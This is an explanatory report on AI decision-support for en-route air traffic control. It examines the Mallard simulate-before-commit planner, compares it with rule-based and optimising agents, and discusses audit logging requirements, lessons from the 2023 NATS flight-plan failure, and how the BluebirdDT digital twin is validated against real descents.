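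An explanation can sometimes make the black box unnecessary. In *Policy Analysis of Safe Vertical Manoeuvring*, a chart of the policy's actions showed that it caused fewer secondary conflicts because it tended to act preventively as well as resolve existing conflicts. The researchers suggest adding preventive action to the analytical methods, which people can already understand.

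## How does simulated lookahead produce advice that people can read?

Agent Mallard, a prototype planner from Project Bluebird, uses human-readable rules instead of a learned policy. It picks from a list of standard manoeuvres and simulates the outcome of each before recommending it. Kent and colleagues call this "simulate before you commit". NASA researchers also built rule-based controller agents, but ran them in simulations only to test procedures offline. The agents didn't use simulation to make decisions.

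Mallard has not been fully implemented, so its algorithm is better evidence of what lookahead could show people than of how well Mallard controls traffic.

### A plan for every aircraft

Kent and colleagues designed Mallard for systemised airspace, where aircraft follow fixed GPS-guided routes instead of headings that a controller picks. Each route has a centreline and a parallel lane 3.5 nautical miles away on each side. This gives three sideways positions to choose from, compared with about 70 headings in ordinary airspace.

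Mallard repeats its planning cycle every few seconds. It takes the position, speed and flight plan of every aircraft that is in the sector or due to enter it within 15 minutes. It then gives each aircraft a baseline plan, which is what the aircraft would do if there were no other traffic. Under this plan, the aircraft climbs to its preferred level, follows its route, and descends as late as it can while still reaching the level agreed with the next sector.

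The building block of every plan is a unit with three parts:

$$\mathcal{P}=\langle C_{\text{trigger}},\;A,\;C_{\text{completion}}\rangle$$

In each unit, *A* is an ordinary instruction, such as "descend to flight level 340". The trigger is the condition that must be true before Mallard issues the instruction, and the completion condition shows that the aircraft has carried it out. Completing one unit often triggers the next. A few units make a manoeuvre, such as moving to a side lane, staying there until another aircraft has passed, and rejoining the centreline. A chain of manoeuvres makes a flight plan, and all the flight plans make the plan for the sector.

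Most triggers refer to the traffic rather than the clock. If a headwind delays the other aircraft by a minute, "Rejoin the centreline at 14:23" becomes wrong, but "Rejoin once the other aircraft has passed and is more than 5 miles away" is still right. The second version also shows a reader what must happen before the aircraft rejoins. The completion condition lets Mallard detect when a pilot hasn't responded. If a trigger never comes true, the aircraft would miss its agreed exit, so Mallard treats the plan as unsafe and starts again.

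### Testing the plans

Mallard simulates all the plans up to an hour ahead in BluebirdDT, the project's digital twin of the airspace and its traffic. A digital twin is a simulation of a real system that engineers build from operational data and check against that data. Each simulated run is called a rollout. In one rollout everything goes as expected, while in others the wind changes or pilots respond late.

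*A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (Pepper, Keane and colleagues, 2026) describes the sources of this variation. The twin draws climbs, descents and cruising speeds from statistical models of past flights, and a simulated pilot can delay each instruction. An agent controlling traffic in the twin sees only the forecast wind, but the aircraft fly in a "true" wind, so the agent's plans have to work even when the forecast is wrong.

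Mallard also tests what would happen if it lost radio contact with every aircraft in the sector. It simulates 15 minutes of traffic in which the aircraft continue along their lanes and receive no further instructions. If two of them would breach the separation minimum, Mallard counts this as a conflict, even if the plan would have kept them apart with the radio working. This test is close to a working definition of ensured separation, which Bluebird's two earlier agents, Hawk and Falcon, did not always provide.

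The test should also make Mallard less likely to plan manoeuvres too late. Suppose it plans to descend one of two head-on aircraft two minutes before they meet. If the radio failed three minutes before they met, both would still be at the same level. As long as the simulated failure can begin at any point in the plan, Mallard has to plan the descent earlier.

Random rollouts alone would be a weak test of safety. If 30 rollouts all finish without a breach, the true chance of a breach could still be nearly 10%, and it takes about 300 such rollouts to lower that limit to 1%. The number of rollouts matters much less for a plan that puts two aircraft 1,000 feet apart and maintains that separation.

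### Repairing a conflict

Mallard starts with the earliest conflict, because fixing it may remove or change the later ones. It treats each conflict as a problem between two aircraft and classifies it in three ways:

- whether the aircraft are level, climbing or descending (four combinations)
- whether they are head-on, crossing or flying in parallel
- whether they fly at similar speeds or one is faster (three options, depending on which one).

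Mallard has 36 classes of conflict, each with its own ranked list of strategies that draws on controllers' expertise. The general library starts with moving both aircraft to side lanes, followed by descending one aircraft, climbing one, letting them swap levels while they are in separate lanes, and matching their speeds so that one trails the other. The sixth entry is a placeholder for additional strategies. The order depends on the conflict. When one aircraft is catching up with another, for example, Mallard starts with speed control or a temporary lane change.

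Before applying a strategy, Mallard works out which part of each plan to change. It traces back from the predicted breach to the action each aircraft is carrying out at that moment, such as "stay on the centreline". It then replaces that action with the repair. The aircraft changes lane, but its later descent towards the next sector stays in the plan.

A repair can cause trouble elsewhere, so Mallard simulates the whole sector again after each one. In short form, the search works like this:

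1. Simulate all the plans. If there are no conflicts, accept them and stop.
2. If three repairs are already in place and a conflict remains, reject this combination.
3. Otherwise, take the earliest conflict and look up its strategies.
4. Splice in the highest-ranked strategy not yet tried, and go back to step 1.
5. If that leads nowhere, undo the repair and try the next strategy.
6. If no strategies remain, go back to the previous conflict and change its repair. If there is no previous conflict, use the fallback.

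The fallback is to find unoccupied levels for both aircraft, send them there immediately and alert a human controller. It does not account for fuel use or the agreed exit levels. Kent and colleagues count any use of the fallback in their tests as a failure.

Mallard also has a rule to stop the search from looping. After Mallard moves an aircraft to the right, later repairs can move it further right but not back to the left until the original conflict has passed. The same applies to climbs and descents.

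### An example with three aircraft

This example is invented, and it ignores the convention that aircraft flying in opposite directions use different levels. Aircraft A is flying east and aircraft B is flying west, both at flight level 350 on the centreline of the same route. They are 160 miles apart, each flying at 480 knots, so they will meet in ten minutes.

Mallard's preferred strategy for a head-on conflict is to move each aircraft to the lane on its right. Aircraft A moves to the southern lane and aircraft B to the northern one, which puts them 7 miles apart. The routes use the RNAV 1 navigation standard, under which aircraft should stay within 1 mile of their track. Even if both stray a full mile towards each other, they are still 5 miles apart. Both aircraft have to move, because if only A changed lanes, it would pass B at 3.5 miles.

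Kent and colleagues overstate slightly when they say that RNAV 1 guarantees the 5 miles. According to the FAA's *ENR 1.16 Performance-Based Navigation (PBN) and Area Navigation (RNAV)*, the "1" means that aircraft should be accurate to within 1 nautical mile at least 95% of the time. If navigation errors followed a bell curve and only just met the standard, about 0.3% of these passes would be closer than 5 miles. GPS-guided aircraft probably do much better than that, but the risk isn't zero.

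A third aircraft, C, is also flying east at level 350, on a neighbouring route 8 miles south of the first centreline. It will be alongside A when A and B meet. C isn't a problem while A stays on the centreline, but moving A to the southern lane would bring it 3.5 miles closer to C, and the simulation shows them only 4.5 miles apart. Sending A and B to their left instead would put B in the southern lane, where it would also pass 4.5 miles from C.

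Mallard next searches for a repair to the conflict between A and C. A can't move back to the left, and C can't move right because its route runs along the sector boundary and has no lane on that side. C also has other aircraft alongside it at every level from 330 to 370. If C descends to 340, it conflicts with the aircraft there. If that aircraft descends to 330, it conflicts with the next one. A conflict remains after three repairs, so Mallard rejects the combination. Climbing C fails in the same way, and so does changing A's level from the southern lane.

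Having run out of repairs, Mallard abandons the lane change, puts A and B back on the centreline and tries its next strategy, which is to descend B to level 340. B then passes 1,000 feet below A and 8 miles from the nearest aircraft at its own level. If the radio fails once B is level, they stay apart. Mallard accepts the plan, and B's flight plan now has two new units:

| Trigger | Action | Completion |
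|---|---|---|
| Immediately | Descend to flight level 340 | B is level at 340 |
| A has passed and is more than 5 miles away | Climb to flight level 350 | B is level at 350 |

The example also shows a flaw in the order of the search. If level 330 beside C had been empty, Mallard could have moved A and B to side lanes, descended C to 340, and descended the aircraft below C to 330. It would have accepted that plan, with three repairs and four aircraft, before trying to descend B alone.

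The search may often find simple plans first, as Kent and colleagues expect, but it isn't guaranteed to, because the published algorithm explores everything that follows from its top-ranked strategy before it tries the next one. Trying every plan with one repair before any plan with two would fix this and require at most about 50 extra simulations.

### The cost of simulating everything

With six strategies for each conflict and up to three repairs, the search may need 1 + 6 + 36 + 216 = 259 simulations of the airspace. Pepper and colleagues report that the twin runs a single sector about 50 times faster than real time, and the simplest scenarios up to 200 times faster. At 50 times, simulating an hour of traffic takes 72 seconds, so 259 simulations take more than five hours. Even at 200 times, with only one rollout of each plan, the search takes 78 minutes, but A and B meet in ten minutes.

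The worst case should be rare, because the search stops at the first plan that works and the rule against reversing a turn or climb removes many branches. But even at the highest speed, simulating an hour of traffic once takes 18 seconds, which is long for a cycle that repeats every few seconds. Kent and colleagues suggest testing several strategies at once on different processor cores. Mallard could also simulate a shorter period or only the nearby aircraft, but it might then miss a later conflict.

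The planner in *Solution space path planning* (Zou, Lyu and Borst, 2026) is much faster because it simulates less. It finds the points an aircraft can reach without a conflict, then searches among them for the quickest route. It plans one aircraft at a time and treats those already planned as moving obstacles. In tests with 20 aircraft in a Dutch sector, the fastest version took an average of 3.2 milliseconds per aircraft and found a conflict-free route about 99% of the time.

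A controller could test ideas with a tool like that and see the results immediately, whereas waiting over a minute to learn what a climb would do is of little use in a busy sector. However, the planner only turns aircraft, at constant speed, and ignores uncertainty about their future positions. Zou and colleagues suggest compensating for that uncertainty with a wider separation margin, which would help with small errors in the wind forecast but wouldn't test what happens if the radio fails halfway through a plan.

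### How Hawk and Falcon differ

Bluebird's two earlier agents each lack either the plan or the rules. Hawk follows a decision tree that its developers based on interviews with controllers, discussions with instructors and training material. Its main rules deal with safety and conflicts, and a second set is meant to shorten routes and reduce the time aircraft spend below their cruising level.

The rules determine only the next clearance. Hawk might turn aircraft A and B slightly so that they pass safely, then turn them back when a later rule applies. An engineer can see which rule caused the first turn, but nobody can see when the aircraft will turn back, because Hawk hasn't computed that yet. Procter and colleagues note that controllers can only infer a plan from the clearances Hawk has already issued.

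Kent and colleagues say this type of agent is weak because it relies on "procedural validity", the assumption that a standard manoeuvre will be safe whenever the aircraft are arranged in the right pattern. Hawk does simulate a short way ahead, but it might detect a conflict further along, like the one with C, only after it had issued the turn.

Falcon plans each aircraft's whole path through the sector as a series of waypoints and levels. When an aircraft is about to enter, Falcon looks for the aircraft's most efficient plan and identifies which other aircraft get in the way, then which aircraft get in the way of those. It then optimises the whole group's plans together.

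Its optimisation method, CMA-ES, is loosely modelled on evolution. It generates a batch of random variations on a plan and scores each for safety, efficiency and whether the aircraft reach their agreed exits. It then generates the next batch around the variations that scored best, repeating the process many times.

Falcon can show the complete intended path of every aircraft, with the points where it plans to issue clearances. But if a controller asks why an aircraft turns at one waypoint and not 10 miles later, the answer is that this path scored better than the others Falcon tried. Carvell and colleagues found that Falcon tends to produce highly optimised paths rather than orderly, repeatable ones, so its solutions look less like the techniques that trainees learn. Controllers also found its behaviour harder to interpret than Hawk's, even though they could see more of its plan.

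| Agent | How it chooses | Plan it can show | Reason it can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawk | Applies expert rules | Next clearance only | The rule that applied |
| Falcon | Optimises whole paths | Every aircraft's full path | The aircraft in the way, and a score |
| Mallard | Simulates ranked strategies | Every aircraft's instructions and triggers | The conflict, the strategies that failed and the one that passed |

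### A readable plan can hide the reason for it

All three agents could have told B to descend to level 340, and so could a black-box system. Engineers could use the reinforcement-learning policy from the previous section to simulate the next ten minutes of traffic and draw the result on a map. A controller could easily read that plan and see whether the aircraft stayed apart, but would learn nothing about why the policy chose those turns.

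Simulated lookahead lets people read the consequences of advice, however the advice was produced. They can also read the reasons for Mallard's advice, because Mallard chooses from a short list of named strategies and keeps a record of its search.

A controller quoted in Stuff's *Will AI help air traffic controllers keep planes flying safely* (2026) liked the concept of an agent that makes suggestions "if it can demonstrate to me why that's a good idea". A simulation of B passing safely below A would do much to demonstrate this. But the controller might also want to know why the agent didn't use the lanes, which a picture of the final plan can't show.

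In *Towards a unified taxonomy for algorithmic transparency*, Zou and Borst (2026) make a similar distinction for drone traffic. Operational transparency covers the solution, its purpose and its expected outcome. Engineering transparency covers the alternatives that the software explored, how it scored them and how the search proceeded. Between the two they place domain transparency, which covers the constraints that both people and software must respect, such as no-fly zones or the separation minimum.

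A display can help controllers by showing the constraints, even if it recommends nothing. Zou and colleagues mention a display called LORD, which the Maastricht centre developed and introduced in 2024. It builds on diagrams that mark which headings and speeds would cause a conflict and leave the choice to the controller. In the example, such a display could show that C blocks a turn to the south. The controller would then understand the main obstacle to the lane change, whichever algorithm had rejected it.

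Mallard could explain its advice roughly as follows: "A and B are head-on at the same level. Changing lanes would bring A within 4.5 miles of C, and no repair worked. The next strategy, descending B, passed." This explanation is faithful because it describes the steps that produced the advice.

However, the explanation doesn't include the reason the list puts lane changes before descents. Kent and colleagues chose that order with controllers when they designed Mallard, based on a judgement about good practice that isn't in the search record. The record also doesn't show whether climbing B would have been better, because Mallard stopped before trying it, but Mallard could run that simulation on request.

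The 4.5-mile figure also comes from a prediction, and part of the twin's aircraft performance model is machine-learned. A person can read that C is the obstacle without learning why the twin predicts that C will be there.

Zou and colleagues' planner chooses routes for reasons that the routes don't show. When the researchers gave separation more weight, the average closest distance between pairs of aircraft rose from 39 to 41 miles, but the average delay rose from 13 to 74 seconds. Both sets of routes are equally easy to read, but a controller couldn't tell from either which setting was used. An aircraft may also get a detour only because the software planned it last, when the others had already taken the direct routes.

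They call their planner interpretable because anyone can trace its search, but they add that tracing a search isn't the same as understanding it. For example, a record of 259 simulations would be traceable, but no controller would have time to read it.

### One display for live traffic and another for training

Kent and colleagues propose showing less during live operations than in training. The live display would show each aircraft's proposed path, the points where Mallard predicts it will issue instructions, and any clearances ready for the controller to review. It would also show conflict alerts with suggested solutions. For aircraft B, the controller would see a descent now and a climb after A has passed. Mallard's reasoning would stay hidden unless the controller asked for it.

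The training display would add a list of the trigger, action and completion conditions for each aircraft, and a history of how Mallard resolved each conflict. Users could move along a timeline to see the conflict, its class, the chosen strategy and the resulting changes. In a screenshot from the prototype, one aircraft will descend through another's level in about 13 minutes. The radar shows their horizontal positions, and a panel below shows their levels. An instructor could use the history to check whether Mallard's choices match good practice.

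The division makes sense when time is short, but hiding the reasons could cause problems in cases like the example. Changing lanes is the standard solution to a head-on conflict in this airspace, so a controller who sees "descend B" may well override the advice and change lanes instead. That would create the conflict with C that Mallard had already found. When Mallard rejects the usual solution, the live display should probably show which aircraft that solution would conflict with. Kent and colleagues have built prototypes of both displays but haven't yet evaluated them with controllers.

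### Mallard's limits

Mallard's most obvious limit is that it needs airspace with fixed routes and properly spaced lanes, and aircraft that follow them. If storms force aircraft off those routes, human controllers have to take over, probably when they are already busy.

Mallard also handles conflicts two aircraft at a time. It catches many side effects by simulating the whole sector after each repair, but Kent and colleagues accept that it may fail to resolve conflicts in a dense cluster of aircraft. Three aircraft might need a solution that involves all of them at once, and Mallard can find that solution only if it is a sequence of solutions for pairs.

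The depth limit could be a problem even in fairly ordinary traffic. The algorithm counts every repair in the sector toward the limit, even when the conflicts are unrelated. If the baseline plans contain four separate conflicts within the hour, the search would fail even if each were easy to solve, because three repairs would leave one conflict unresolved. Keeping earlier repairs from one cycle to the next would help, because Mallard would usually have to handle only one or two new conflicts at a time. Kent and colleagues say they chose the limit during testing and could raise it, but allowing a fourth repair would increase the worst case from 259 simulations to 1,555.

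The fixed library keeps the advice recognisable, but Mallard can't propose a manoeuvre that its designers left out. It also accepts the first safe plan it finds, so it may miss a better one. This is a reasonable trade-off when time is short, as long as nobody describes the plan as the best available.

The fallback seems to break Mallard's own principle, because the published algorithm simulates every ordinary repair before accepting it but issues the fallback without another simulation. The fallback looks for free levels, but an aircraft may have to pass through occupied ones to reach them. Traffic is also likely to be at its most difficult when the fallback is used, because every other option has failed. The controller then has to take over a problem that the software couldn't solve, with two aircraft already changing level.

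The evidence that Mallard works is preliminary. Controllers and instructors in Britain went through example scenarios with the researchers and said that its logic was broadly familiar and its manoeuvres sound. They also suggested changes to how it ranks strategies. In early tests on a few simple training scenarios, Mallard resolved conflicts without causing new ones. Kent and colleagues list the plan structure, conflict detection and the core strategies among the finished components, but not the full backtracking search, although some version must exist if they used tests to choose its depth. As of January 2026, they had not yet tested Mallard on the full set of training exercises, which include several conflicts at once and repairs that cause new conflicts.

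## What must be recorded so that a decision can be audited?

ICAO's Annex 11 and Regulation (EU) 2017/373 already require air traffic centres to record radio conversations and surveillance data, such as radar, and to keep the recordings for at least 30 days, or longer if they are needed for an investigation. ICAO's procedures set the same period for flight progress data, such as each aircraft's cleared level. EU centres must normally also record the sound around each controller's workstation and keep the latest 24 hours.

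In the last section's example, Mallard recommended that aircraft B descend to flight level 340 to avoid aircraft A, because a third aircraft, C, ruled out the usual lane change. An investigator could establish from the existing recordings when the controller gave that clearance, whether the pilot read it back correctly and how close B came to A. But the recordings wouldn't show which wind forecast the tool had used or which other options it had evaluated. They might not even show that a tool had suggested the descent.

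### What the proposed rules would add

In objective EXP-09, EASA asks the developer to provide a way to record, and later retrieve, the data needed to explain the system's behaviour and its interactions with the user. EASA expects three groups to use these data. The centre checks that its staff are using the tool safely. The developer looks for unexpected behaviour, including any drift in the traffic away from the conditions it designed the system for. Accident investigators reconstruct what happened. One recording system can serve all three groups, and it doesn't have to be part of the AI system.

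To meet the objective, EASA suggests that data for routine monitoring should show the nature, time and severity of each deviation from expected behaviour. For investigations, the developer may also need to record voice communications or images of the workstation.

Recording should run whenever the system is operating. If a conflict-detection tool logged data only when it gave advice, its log would have no record of the conflicts it missed.

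EASA suggests recording the inputs and outputs but doesn't mention the steps in between. A developer could argue that recording the input traffic and the output "descend B" is enough. An authority could reply that EXP-09 covers whatever is necessary to explain the behaviour, which for a planner should include the plans it rejected. EASA doesn't set a retention period there either, and says only that the storage must hold data for long periods without power.

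Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically while they operate. According to the German engineering association VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), one purpose is to capture events that could indicate new risks or significant modifications. The Act's high-risk requirements reach air traffic control only through aviation rules, so EASA's draft, NPA 2025-07, should lead to some equivalent logging duty.

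The Act also sets a six-month minimum for keeping logs, but in a different section that the aviation rules don't have to take into account, so those rules could set a minimum of 30 days instead. ISO/IEC's general standard on AI logging (2025) is still a draft, with publication listed for June 2027.

### Two logs of the same clearance

Suppose a black-box policy and a lookahead planner both recommend that B descend to level 340. The table shows what an auditor would need to reconstruct the advice and what a good log from each tool could contain.

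| What the auditor needs | Black-box log | Lookahead log |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic data as received | Positions, levels and speeds of A, B and C | The same, plus flight plans |
| Software version | The program and its trained weights | The planner, its list of strategies and its aircraft performance model |
| Wind | The forecast, if the policy uses one | The forecast and the variations tried in each rollout |
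| Random seeds | Needed only if the policy chooses partly at random | One for each rollout |
| Options rejected | At most, a score for each possible action | "Lane change: A within 4.5 miles of C, repairs failed" |
| Expected result | None | B passes 1,000 feet below A, then climbs |
| Advice | "Descend B to 340" | The same, plus the later climb and its trigger |
| What the controller saw | The instruction and any explanation | The predicted paths, and the reasons if the controller opened them |
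| What the controller did | Accepted after six seconds | The same |

Much of the table is the same for both tools. The main difference is the expected result, which matters most if something goes wrong. Suppose B comes too close to another aircraft, D, while descending. With either log, the auditor can check whether D was in the traffic data. If it was, the auditor can use the lookahead log to compare the planner's predicted path for B with the radar recording. This might show that B descended more slowly than predicted, or that the pilot responded late. The black-box log contains no prediction, so the auditor would have to rerun the policy with altered inputs and infer what it had responded to.

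An auditor needs the wind forecast that was available to the AI tool at the time, even if the forecast was wrong. Rerunning the case with better wind data could produce different advice, which could make a sound tool look faulty or hide a real fault. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (Keane, Pepper and colleagues, 2026) describes a replay mode in Project Bluebird's digital twin that reproduces past traffic from recorded radar and clearances. The replay uses post-processed wind data, which is sensible for simulating past traffic but not for auditing advice.

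The log has to identify which radar update the tool used, because the radar data arrive only every 6 seconds, as Keane and colleagues note. In that time, two aircraft flying head-on at 480 knots each get 1.6 nautical miles closer.

A random seed is the number that starts a computer's random number generator. With the same seed, the software should draw the same wind errors and pilot delays again. The seed may not be enough to reproduce a decision if the planner tests several strategies at once and accepts the first safe plan to finish, since the order in which they finish could change between runs. The log should therefore store the result as well as the seed.

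The last row depends on what the tool does when the controller doesn't respond. In an execution mode like the one Pérez-Castán and colleagues describe, the log must show whether the controller accepted the manoeuvre or ran out of time to reject it.

### What the logs showed in August 2023

On 28 August 2023, NATS's flight planning software failed, affecting more than 700,000 passengers and others. The software contained no AI, but its failure is a good test of how much investigators can learn from logs. An independent panel investigated it for the CAA's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024).

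The software, called FPRSA-R, extracts the UK part of each flight plan for controllers. That morning it received a plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. It found where the aircraft would enter UK airspace and then looked for the exit point. The first two candidates weren't in the airline's original plan, so it tried a third, DVL, the code for Deauville in France. The original plan did include DVL, but as the code for Devil's Lake in North Dakota.

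The software now had a flight plan in which the aircraft left the UK long before it arrived. It shut itself down to avoid passing bad data to controllers. The backup ran the same code and shut down too. This took about 20 seconds. Staff then had to enter flight plans by hand, at about 60 an hour instead of the usual 700 to 800 in a busy period.

According to NATS's investigation, the log entry recorded that a problem had occurred and when, but not what the problem was. It didn't identify the flight plan. Engineers restarted the software several times, and each time the messaging system sent it the same plan again.

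The engineers ruled out a single bad flight plan because they had put new messages on hold and believed that nothing was reaching the software, but the plan was in a different queue, which the hold didn't affect. They requested more detailed logs at 12:26, almost four hours after the failure. NATS's specialist found the error message but had never seen it. The supplier joined at 12:39, worked out that one message was arriving repeatedly, and had staff isolate it at 12:58, before it knew why the message caused the failure.

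The detailed logs contained a useful clue, but the people who first needed it didn't have it, and the specialist who had it couldn't interpret it. A log entry that named the flight plan would probably have saved hours. For the same reason, an AI adviser's log should link every error to a particular aircraft and radar update.

The engineers also lacked clear documentation of how the systems were connected. NATS classed this as a minor finding and said that keeping an up-to-date map of its systems was "effectively impossible", but the CAA's panel considered it major. The panel seems right, especially for an AI adviser that takes radar, wind and flight-plan data from other systems. An auditor with only the adviser's log could easily look for the fault in the wrong place.

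Other recordings were more useful afterwards. NATS analysed radar, flight data and safety alerts from the day of the failure and found that it had caused no flight safety events. In June 2024, NATS tested the original 2018 version of the software and found that this version could have sent the troublesome plan for manual processing and kept working. No log from the day could have shown this, because it took a test of an old version against a known input. A centre should therefore keep old software versions as well as logs.

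### Tracing a requirement to the code

NATS hadn't known that the 2018 version had a check that recognised nonsensical routes. Software assurance is supposed to prevent surprises like this. The main standard for air traffic software is called ED-109A in Europe and DO-278A in the United States. At its more demanding levels, developers link each requirement to more detailed requirements, to the code that implements them and to the tests that check them. They can follow these links forwards to find requirements that nobody has implemented, and backwards to find code that no requirement explains.

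At NATS, the links had a gap. The formal requirement was to calculate the UK part of a route from its entry and exit points. NATS had described the individual steps in a separate guide but had not made all of them formal requirements, and when writing the code, the supplier missed one that would have prevented the failure. Tests of the overall output on large volumes of past and simulated flight plans did not expose the problem, and neither did more than 15 million real plans.

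Nobody can test every combination, so NATS recommended only that it keep applying its existing design methods. But in this case NATS had anticipated the condition and written it down. The panel recommended a review of how NATS assures its software.

This method is much harder to apply to learned components. With a neural network, the developer can link a requirement to training examples and tests, but not to particular weights. The backward check doesn't work either, because nobody can identify the weights that serve no requirement.

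Code coverage, the share of the code that tests have run, is also nearly useless for neural networks. In conventional software, a line that never runs during testing may contain a fault. A typical neural network does the same calculations for every input, so one test can run every line and show almost nothing about how the network behaves in other traffic.

EASA considers a model's behaviour inseparable from its data and learning process, so the audit trail has to include the exact training data, how people labelled them and the training settings. These records link a behaviour to its source less firmly than a line of code does, because they show where the behaviour might have come from but not that the model will always behave that way.

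Lookahead restores some of the stronger links, because an engineer can trace the planner's separation check to a requirement and test it like any other code. But Mallard's simulations use a partly learned model of aircraft performance, which needs a separate record of its data and training.

### When does a changed model need a new assessment?

FPRSA-R lost its useful check in 2021, when the supplier substantially rewrote the software for a change to the airspace over Scotland. The CAA didn't audit the rewrite because it considered the changes unlikely to introduce significant safety risks.

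Retraining a network could do the same kind of damage less visibly. The new model might perform better on average but lose a useful behavior that nobody had specified. Comparing the old and new code wouldn't reveal the loss, since the code might be identical.

Air traffic providers must assess changes to their functional systems and notify the authority, which chooses which changes to review. From 2020 to 2023, NATS notified the CAA of 306 changes, and the CAA audited 93, or about 30%. The CAA had two engineering inspectors dedicated to en-route systems in that period, down from three, and the panel thought the CAA's resources looked limited.

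How the provider describes a change can therefore affect whether it is audited. The CAA had skipped audits of FPRSA-R's upgrades largely because they involved no significant functional change and a failure would have little effect on safety. A retrained conflict adviser could keep the same function, display and code, and so look like a minor update even though its weights had changed. It would be safer to treat any change to the weights, or to a model that supplies the adviser with predictions, as a change to the system's function until tests show otherwise.

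The developer can compare the old and new versions by running both on 10,000 situations from recorded traffic. If the advice differs in 50, controllers and engineers can examine them all, but if it differs in 3,000, the developer has in effect built a new tool. A small number of differences doesn't prove that the new version is reliable, because the recordings may contain none of the rare situations in which it does badly.

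A model may need reassessment even if nobody has changed it, because new routes, different aircraft types or a revised agreement with the next sector can move traffic away from the conditions in the training data. EASA wants developers to look for this drift in their recordings. A log of errors alone would be of little use for this, since developers also need to know what ordinary traffic looks like.

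### Can anyone read all this?

A complete lookahead log could be very large. Mallard's worst-case search involves 259 simulations, each covering an hour of traffic. With 15 aircraft and a position every 6 seconds, one search would produce about 2.3 million predicted positions, even with only one rollout per plan. If no one can review a log that size, keeping it may only make the system appear auditable.

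An investigator normally starts from one event and needs the few entries around it, though it is fair to object to handing over a disk full of positions. For trends, EASA expects software to be able to process the data and asks for tools that convert them into a form people can understand. Software could count how often controllers reject advice, or list every case where an aircraft came much closer to another than the planner had predicted.

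The log could keep the inputs, versions, random seeds, chosen plan and a short reason for each rejection, and the system could regenerate the predicted positions on request instead of storing them. This works only if a replay gives exactly the same result. The centre should test that regularly, for example by replaying a sample of the previous day's advice, and store more detail if the results don't match.

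Automatic searches find only what someone has thought to look for, so people still need to read a random sample of ordinary cases. In August 2023, though, the first log entry was short, so size wasn't the difficulty.

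## How are the simulator and its plans tested?

In the earlier example, Mallard rejected a lane change because, in a simulator, it brought aircraft A within 4.5 miles of aircraft C. If the simulator has the wrong speed for C, the plan and the log will be just as easy to read, but the reason for the descent will be false. Someone therefore has to test whether simulated aircraft fly like real ones, and whether an agent that relies on them controls traffic well. Project Bluebird has published results on both, but it hasn't yet examined Mallard.

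### Physics with a learned correction

BluebirdDT, the project's digital twin, covers the airspace of the London Area Control Centre from 19,500 to 66,000 feet. In a typical test, it simulates how aircraft in one sector respond to the agent's clearances and replays recorded tracks for aircraft outside that sector.

The twin's trajectory predictor starts from BADA, EUROCONTROL's standard model of aircraft performance, which calculates how fast an aircraft climbs or descends from an energy balance. Without its temperature correction, the equation that Keane and colleagues give is

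$$\frac{dh}{dt}=\frac{(T-D)\,V}{mg}\,f$$

where *T* is thrust, *D* is drag, *V* is true airspeed, *m* is mass and *g* is gravity. The factor *f* is the share of the energy that changes the aircraft's height instead of its speed. In a descent, drag exceeds thrust, so the result is negative.

BADA's standard values for an aircraft type often don't match how airlines fly it over London, so the researchers replace some of them with values learned from recorded flights. For descents, the drag at height *h* becomes

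$$D(h)=\mu_D(h)+\sum_i \alpha_i\,\phi_i(h)$$

Here *μ<sub>D</sub>* is the average drag curve, each *φ<sub>i</sub>* is a typical way flights differ from that average, and *α<sub>i</sub>* is how strongly one flight differs in that way. Airspeed has a similar correction, and in climbs the model corrects thrust instead of drag. For each simulated flight, the twin draws the *α* values at random from a distribution fitted to past flights of the same type. Setting them all to zero gives a single most likely path.

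An example with round, invented figures shows roughly how much the correction matters. Suppose a 60-tonne airliner is descending with negligible thrust, 35,000 newtons of drag and a true airspeed of 220 metres per second. If all the energy comes from height, it loses about 2,575 feet a minute. With 10% more drag it loses about 260 feet a minute more, so after four minutes the two predictions differ by about 1,000 feet, which is the vertical separation minimum.

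The physics keeps the learned part within plausible limits, but "drag" may be a misleading name for what the model has learned. Pepper and colleagues attribute the variation in descents mainly to airspace and airline procedures. A high drag value could therefore reflect an airline's habits, and an engineer would waste time looking for an aerodynamic cause. The correction could also be wrong for an airline or route that was rare in the training data, and even a readable plan would not show the error.

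### An assurance case with gaps left in it

In January 2026, Keane and colleagues published an outline assurance case for the twin. Its top claim is that the twin "has sufficient fidelity and accuracy for its intended uses". Accuracy is how closely the output matches real data, and fidelity is how realistically and completely the twin represents the airspace.

Four arguments support the claim, covering the incoming data, the virtual airspace, the trajectory predictor and the connection to AI agents. Each one relies on those before it. For example, the records sometimes contain "descend now" when the controller said "descend when ready". The simulated aircraft descends at once while the real one stays level for several minutes, so the predictor appears wrong even though the fault is in the data. The researchers use radar tracks to measure when the pilot began descending, then correct the recorded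 instruction.

The twin also still doesn't support holding patterns or clearances such as "speed 220 knots 12 miles before" a given point. It treats an instruction to fly at a certain speed or faster as an instruction to fly at exactly that speed, so the rollouts leave out the faster speeds that the clearance allows.

The twin is intended for training and testing agents. Keane and colleagues leave out safety, security and explainability, and they don't yet claim to have assured the twin even for this use. NATS (2026) has used a platform based on the twin, called BLADE, to assess trainee controllers during recruitment. A simulator could be good enough to assess trainees but far too inaccurate to support advice on live traffic. For operational use, Keane and colleagues expect stricter thresholds, a deliberate search for ways the twin can fail, and measures of its worst errors as well as its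 average ones.

### Descending Boeing 737-800s

The most detailed published evidence covers descents by the Boeing 737-800. It is the most common aircraft in this airspace, and descent is the hardest phase to predict. The researchers compared simulated descents with real ones held back from training, using measures including the time each aircraft took to reach the bottom of its descent.

They used two measures to compare simulated and real descent times. The Wasserstein distance is the average gap between the two sets of times after sorting each from shortest to longest and pairing them in order. It was 31.8 seconds. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance is the largest difference between the shares of simulated and real flights that have finished descending by any given time. It was 0.158, or about 16 percentage points.

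An aircraft descending at 2,000 feet a minute covers about 1,060 feet in 31.8 seconds, so the gap isn't trivial. However, it is measured between two populations, and a controller cares about particular aircraft. Suppose two real descents take 15 and 20 minutes, and the simulator predicts 20 for the first and 15 for the second. The Wasserstein distance is zero, even though both predictions are wrong by five minutes.

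The twin's results show how much these two kinds of error can differ. In a separate test, Pepper and colleagues ran the twin in its most-likely-path mode on a week of traffic and compared the simulated flights with the actual ones.

| Descending 737-800s | Distance between simulated and real populations | Average error of predictions, twin | Average error of predictions, BADA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate of descent | 180–187 feet a minute | 566 feet a minute | 1,009 feet a minute |
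| Calibrated airspeed | 2.7–4.5 knots | 16.8 knots | 23.0 knots |

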